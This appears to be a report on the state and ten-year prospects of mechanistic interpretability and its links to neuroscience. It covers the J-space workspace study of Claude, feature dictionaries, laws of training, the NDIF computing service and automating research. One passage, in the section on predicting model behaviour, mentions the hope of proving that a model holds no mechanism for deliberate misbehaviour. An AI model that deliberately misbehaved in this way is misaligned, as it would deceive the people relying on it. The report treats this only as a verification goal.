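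People benefited from seeing varied examples early in training, but transformers didn't. Plain feed-forward networks learned the training problems but not the rule, so Li and Webb's finding that attention is unnecessary may not extend to other tasks.

This is good evidence that variety pushes both kinds of learner towards rules. It doesn't show that they use the same mechanism, because any sensible learner would memorise when the same few items keep recurring and look for a rule when items don't repeat.

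Older theories already proposed two kinds of learning. Russin and colleagues' hypothesis about people is new in that both happen in one network, and earlier experience determines which tasks benefit from practice in blocks. Russin and colleagues predict that mixed practice should help people with the rotated animal task, which nobody had tested, but that result could easily fit a theory with two separate systems too. A more decisive experiment would give people many sessions of rotated tasks and then teach them a new one. If blocks come to help with rotated tasks, as they did for the network, the advantage of blocks is at least partly learned. Even a modest shift would be evidence of this, because adults already have decades of experience with simple rules.

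### A workspace made of words

People can describe a problem they are working on, but not how they keep their balance. *Global workspace theory* explains the difference by how information travels in the brain. Many specialised processes run in parallel, outside awareness. They compete for a shared workspace that holds very little, and whatever gets in is broadcast to the other processes, so a person can talk about it, remember it and reason with it. In the version that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, entry involves *ignition*, a sudden burst of activity sustained by feedback loops between brain areas. The theory is about *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning and action. People disagree about whether it also explains what experiences feel like.

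In July 2026 a team at Anthropic claimed to have found something similar in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model ready to say a certain word, now or later. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

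J = average of (change in the final vector ÷ change in the vector at this layer)

word scores = output weights × J × activations at this layer

(The full method also rescales the vectors and turns the scores into probabilities.) A direction might raise the score of "France" in one text for reasons peculiar to that text, so the method averages across many texts and keeps only the effects that recur. The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the *J-space* consists of the activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions.

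The team then tested whether the J-space does what a workspace should:

- *Report.* It contains what the model is ready to put into words. This is true by construction, since that is how they found it.
- *Control.* When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. The lens meanwhile showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done".
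- *Reasoning.* They could exchange two words in the J-space, leave the rest of the activations alone, and see whether the model's conclusions changed.
- *Flexible use.* Anthropic gives the example of "France", which the model can use to find the capital, the currency or the continent.
- *Selectivity.* With the J-space blocked, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

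If a model reasons with things it might say, changing what it would say should change what it does. In the most surprising test, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, though they had never trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" now appeared in the J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. I find this test more convincing than the readouts because it began with a prediction that could easily have failed.

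### How much of the theory does Claude fit?

Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space has many of a workspace's functions but only some of its structure. Claude has no clearly separate processors competing for entry. Information moves forward through the layers in a single pass, without the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. There is some competition for the J-space, but it is unclear whether anything like ignition happens. These are large gaps for Dehaene and Naccache's version of the theory, in which ignition and feedback are central.

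The method gives each token a direction, but the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions may together cover the whole stream. What counts as J-space then depends on how many directions may be active at once, and the team calls its choice of this number somewhat arbitrary. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token. And since the averaging favours directions that affect the output in many contexts, some of the J-space's wide influence may come from how the researchers chose it. Testing this requires comparing the J-space with other directions that affect the output just as strongly.

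Anthropic published comments by outside experts alongside the paper. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. This probably improved the paper, but it means their commentary is not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experience.

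The broad idea is already an old theory about people, and without ignition or feedback, the J-space so far resembles what that theory describes only in function. The J-space also suggests a more specific idea, that our deliberate reasoning uses the same representations that prepare us to speak. Some people with global aphasia can still play chess, which is a problem for a strong version of this idea.

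To test a weaker version, researchers could record brain activity while people prepare to name things in many different contexts, and average over the contexts as the lens does. The same people would then silently answer questions with an unstated middle step, such as which currency people use in the country whose capital is Paris. If the hypothesis is right, the pattern for saying "France" should appear before the answer, and should be weaker when people get the answer wrong. It should also appear when the question and the possible answers are pictures. If people solve the picture version just as well without that pattern, human reasoning doesn't depend on being ready to say the words.

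## What could the science achieve in ten years, and what would that take?

Researchers who study trained networks don't seem to have an agreed plan for the next ten years, but neuroscientists in the United States do. The National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative has published a road map for the decade. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* lists the plan's four priorities, one of which is "NeuroAI", the overlap of neuroscience and AI research, and reports that nobody yet knows whether the plan is feasible.

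Simon and colleagues list ten open questions about neural networks that they expect learning mechanics to answer within a decade. Sharkey and colleagues describe many more problems but set no dates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) separates medium-term goals from long-term ones but also sets no dates. Pavlick envisions joint work with neuroscience on a timescale of decades.

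These programmes overlap enough to give four goals. Some of the signs of success below come from the programmes, and the rest are this report's suggestions.

| Goal | Sign of success | Origin of the sign |
|---|---|---|
| A settled vocabulary of parts | A definition of "feature" that follows from how networks learn | Simon and colleagues |
| | Two teams study a new model separately and list mostly the same parts | Suggested here |
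| Predictions on new inputs | Knowledge of a model's mechanisms predicts its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs | Sharkey and colleagues |
| | It predicts individual mistakes better than a forecaster who has seen only outputs | Suggested here |
| Laws of training | Theorists calculate how fast a model's loss will fall with more data, before anyone trains it | Simon and colleagues |
| | They also publish a list of the mechanisms that will form, and when | Suggested here |
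| Tested hypotheses about people | Ideas from the brain lead to networks that learn from less data | Pavlick |
| | A mechanism found in a network predicts a new effect in people, and experiments confirm it | Suggested here |

Researchers are a long way from all four. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls the field "far from a complete science of model internals" and warns that it could remain a set of elegant but limited demonstrations.

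### A settled vocabulary of parts

The 2026 neuron audits reopened the question of what a network's basic parts are, and current dictionaries of features lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions were then only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

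Other researchers also found that they could predict the size of the errors, and much of their direction, from a weighted sum of the original activations, so the autoencoder is missing something systematic. A larger dictionary would reduce the errors, but a dictionary with a separate entry for every piece of data would explain nothing.

The dictionary's contents also depend on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained on the kind of text that models first learn from generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chatbot conversations did. A list of a network's basic parts shouldn't depend on which text was used to find them.

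Simon and colleagues want a mathematical definition of a feature. They also ask whether training favours simple functions in some exact sense. If it does, features and circuits might be the parts of the simplest function that fits the data.

A test of agreement would be possible much sooner. Two teams could study the same unfamiliar model using methods of their own choice, then compare lists of the parts they found. In 2025, two runs of one method on the same activations shared only about 30% of their features, so 80% agreement between different methods would be progress. Both teams could still make the same mistake, so the parts they find would also have to pass Gao's test of replacing the model's activations.

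The main obstacle is that a program needs a measurable target to search for parts. Researchers chose sparsity because they expected sparse features to be readable, but Sharkey and colleagues report that sparsity no longer makes features readable when a program optimises for it too hard. A better target probably requires a definition of a part, which nobody has yet.

### Predicting what a model will do

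Researchers can predict the effects of some interventions, as when they swapped October for April in Llama. Predicting an unaltered model's answer to a new question is harder. Miller and colleagues, cited by Sharkey and colleagues, found that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task without reliably matching its answers on individual examples.

Llama's month questions show why the average isn't enough. Llama gets only 36.3% of the full set right, so someone who knows nothing about its mechanism could predict "wrong" every time and be right about 64% of the time. An explanation has to predict better than that, and it should also beat a forecaster, perhaps another language model, that has studied thousands of Llama's answers but not its activations. To keep the test fair, outsiders should choose the questions after the researchers have written down their explanation.

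Explanations of how models work would be most valuable for rare failures. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, testers need about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Someone who understood the mechanism might find the failure without waiting for it to happen. Sharkey and colleagues describe Chris Olah's hope that researchers could one day show that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. That would take a complete inventory of the model's mechanisms, because the claim is about what the model doesn't contain.

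Gross and colleagues went further with a toy model, proving limits on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, though Sharkey and colleagues note that this was very difficult.

Researchers tend to pick tasks that are simple to define and study, and attempts at arbitrary tasks have gone less well. They also mostly explain how a model chooses a single token, whereas a plan or a long proof takes many. Both habits make larger models look easier to understand than they are. Ten years seems enough to learn to forecast narrow abilities such as arithmetic well. A complete inventory of a leading model's parts by 2036 seems unlikely without a much better way of dividing the model up.

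### Laws of training

Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts when induction heads will form. For most other mechanisms, nobody can predict whether training will produce them.

Simon and colleagues propose a test that concerns the loss. The part of a model's loss that more data can remove follows a power law:

removable loss ∝ (amount of data)^−α

Ten times as much data leaves 79% of this loss if α is 0.1, and 89% if α is 0.05. Engineers currently find α by training a series of models and fitting a curve. A theory would pass the test if researchers could use it to calculate α from measurements of the text, the network's design and the training method.

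A correct α would show how quickly a model improves, but not which mechanisms it uses. Before a training run begins, theorists should also publish a list of the mechanisms they expect to appear, and after how many tokens. They should also name some mechanisms that a rival theory predicts and theirs rules out. Otherwise they could fill the list with induction heads and other mechanisms that nearly every language model learns.

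The main obstacle is that researchers don't know which statistics of natural text determine what a network learns, or whether the statistics that matter change during training. They also don't know why Adam and Muon, two widely used refinements of gradient descent, train language models better than the plain version. Laws worked out for plain gradient descent may therefore fail for real models.

Two ideas could make the problem easier. Simon and colleagues suggest that a finite network may approximate an ideal infinite one, much as a weather forecast on a grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. If so, larger networks might contain the same mechanisms as smaller ones in finer detail, and theorists could test their predictions on small networks, which take less compute. Sharkey and colleagues report evidence that later training mainly strengthens circuits a model already has. Laws about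 the first stage of training might then cover much of the finished model.

### Hypotheses about people

In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*, Pavlick describes a theory of an AI system as a candidate theory of people. She expects AI systems and people to share some mechanisms and to have others that are completely different. She thinks it "extremely unlikely" that they work in exactly the same way and "pretty unlikely" that they have nothing in common.

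So far, researchers have mostly applied ideas from psychology to networks. In the Persuasion interview, Bau gives the example of repeating a short poem. People can do this by remembering its sound or its meaning, though remembering the meaning may produce a paraphrase. Language models also have two routes. Induction heads copy the exact words, while other heads copy the meaning. The heads that copy meaning translate an Italian text if they copy it into a place that clearly calls for Japanese. The similarity is striking, but psychologists already had the idea of two routes.

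A clearer success would be a correct prediction about the mind that came from studying a network. Li and Webb's link between varied training data and variables is a good candidate, because psychologists could test it on infants. Researchers should register such predictions in advance and report the ones that fail, and a second laboratory should repeat each experiment.

The main obstacle is that researchers can't patch activations in people, and the methods they use instead usually leave several explanations open. But one well-tested mechanism would be enough to meet this goal, without an understanding of the whole network, so a first success within ten years seems realistic.

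### Open models and shared computers

All four goals depend on access to models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude let users send inputs and receive outputs, but not observe or alter the computations in between. Pavlick therefore asks for open models that match private ones in size and performance.

Few university groups can run the largest models, even when companies release the weights. A model with 530 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips spread over many machines. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open models were available by then, so the engineering and cost of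 running them were probably part of the reason researchers studied weaker ones.

Their solution is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service led by Northeastern University. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported it with a $9 million grant, which Northeastern University (2024) announced in May. The NSF said at the time that academic researchers had no such access to the internal computations of leading language models.

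NDIF keeps a model in memory on a remote server, so researchers can experiment on it from an ordinary computer. In one example, a researcher writes a few lines of code that set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while it reads "The truth is the", and the model continues with something like "lie" instead of "truth". A program called NNsight turns the code into a small graph of operations and sends it to the server. The server runs the model with the change and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. Many people can share one copy of the model, and another group can repeat the experiment from the saved graph.

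The service is free, but users need a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can run NNsight on their own machines. Llama-3.1-405B, from 2024, is the largest model listed on NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Shared computers therefore solve the problem of model size, but companies still keep their best models private.

A science of training also needs more than weights. Biologists have the fruit fly, which thousands of laboratories study, comparing their results. Sharkey and colleagues say interpretability researchers haven't agreed on an equivalent. They say it should be open, cheap to use and representative of other models, with public training data, a training process that others can repeat, and several versions trained from different random starting weights. Researchers also need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. NDIF can load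 these on request, but only if someone has released them.

A larger project at the research institute Ai2, supported by the NSF and the chip maker NVIDIA, may help. Almeida (2026), in *NSF and NVIDIA Are Spending $152 Million to Build an Open AI*, reports that it will release fully open models, with their weights, training data, code and documentation. The project is meant to give scientists in general a model to work with, so it may not produce many versions of the same model. For finding laws of training, ten small models that differ only in their starting weights might be more useful than one large one.

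### Money and people

Pavlick wants funding over "decades, not years", for work that falls outside commercial priorities. Much of the available money covers shorter periods. Granted AI, a website about grants, describes a June 2026 request for information from the NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, about projects of $750,000 to $3 million. Some of these concern interpretability that holds up in adversarial and high-stakes conditions. Funding of this size can support a small team for a few years, but it is poorly suited to a decade-long public series of models or a study that follows the same children as they learn to speak.

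The number of researchers is growing quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 mechanistic interpretability papers at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. But papers are easier to produce than reliable findings. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao points out that a more rigorous account of a familiar kind of circuit looks no more impressive than the old one, so few people want to write it. He thinks the field has to change what it rewards.

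The work also needs people with unusual combinations of skills. Someone who tests whether infants use a mechanism found in a network has to understand both causal interventions and developmental psychology. According to the award text on HigherGov, NDIF is supposed to connect experts across many fields and help train a new workforce. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 may finish around 2031, which leaves about five years to produce results and train someone else before the ten years are up.

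### When AI systems do the research

Interpretability involves a lot of slow manual work, such as reading the texts that activate a feature and guessing what they have in common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says automation is probably the only way to make models with trillions of weights completely transparent.

The documented successes in automating interpretability research are mostly in single steps so far. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and AI tools helped with the neuron audits three years later. A program called ACDC finds the parts of a network that matter for a given task, but people still have to choose the task and work out what each part does. Published examples of AI agents that carry out a whole interpretability study are hard to find. The AUTOCOG agents came close by designing experiments and revising theories, but their theories were about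 people's choices, and they didn't look inside a network.

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that even fully automating the existing methods wouldn't give satisfactory explanations. Their objection was mainly to the methods, so the large gains in AI capability since then don't by themselves answer it. An agent that uses a bad dictionary of features will just produce bad explanations faster. Agents would help more if they could invent better methods.

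Automation also can't shorten a study by more than the share of the work it takes over. Suppose a study takes 100 days, of which 80 are spent running experiments and labelling parts, and 20 are spent by people choosing the question and checking the answer. If agents do the first part ten times faster, the study takes 28 days. If they do it a thousand times faster, the study still takes about 20 days.

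The first two goals could gain the most, since researchers can test parts and predictions on existing models at any hour. Finding laws of training requires new training runs, so computing power would still limit progress. Experiments on people would speed up least. An agent can design a study of infants in minutes, but researchers would still have to wait for the infants to develop.

Checking becomes more important as the number of explanations grows. Suppose agents test 10,000 explanations, 100 of which are true, at the usual 5% threshold. Even if every true explanation passes, about 495 false ones will too, so only about one in six of those that pass will be true. Agents could remove many errors by repeating the tests on new data and random networks, but not errors that come from misunderstanding what the tests measure.

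People might also fail to understand what the agents find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list the limits of human comprehension among the field's unsolved problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that AI can predict DNA and protein sequences from patterns that people often find hard to understand. These predictions, he says, give little biological insight. He thinks interpretability can help.

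Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. This is encouraging, but grandmasters already know a great deal about chess, and nobody knows the inside of a language model that well.

Researchers can measure whether people understand an explanation of a model. One group could study the explanation for an hour while another studies examples of the model's behaviour, and both could then try to predict the model's answers to new questions. If the groups do equally well, the explanation helped people predict the answers no better than the examples did. An AI system might still use it to predict or control the model. Even a formal proof that no person could follow could be useful, because a simple program could check each step. But psychologists couldn't easily turn such a proof into a hypothesis about people.

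### Will the findings outlast today's networks?

Sharkey and colleagues report that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has covered one kind of image network, BERT-like text models and GPT-like text models. Future models may work differently. Bau says in the Persuasion interview that he wouldn't place "a long-term bet on any particular architecture". He mentions the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wants systems to model the physical world as well as what people write about it, and thinks this requires different designs. Image generators already use methods unlike those of most language models, although transformers also work for many of these tasks.

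Some of today's findings may become obsolete because researchers start building models that are easier to understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* recommends this approach, for instance through training that encourages models to use few parts at a time. Many such models have performed worse than ordinary ones, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and superposition has tended to return. If a later attempt succeeds, exactly how Llama combines the circles it uses to represent numbers will matter much less.

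Findings about a particular neuron or layer are the most likely to become obsolete. Methods have a better chance of lasting, because researchers can patch activations in almost any network. Some interpretability methods already work on *state space models*, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at every earlier token.

Findings that depend on the task or the data could last longer still. Months will still repeat every year and people will still repeat names, so new kinds of network may also represent months in a circle and develop ways of copying names. Li and Webb's plain feed-forward network formed a variable without attention, which is a small piece of evidence for this view. Researchers could test the view properly by writing down which known mechanisms they expect to find in the next successful design before they look inside it.

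Hypotheses about people are less likely to become outdated when network architectures change, because they depend on evidence from people. If experiments show that infants learn abstract patterns only from varied examples, that will still be true if nobody uses transformers in 2036.
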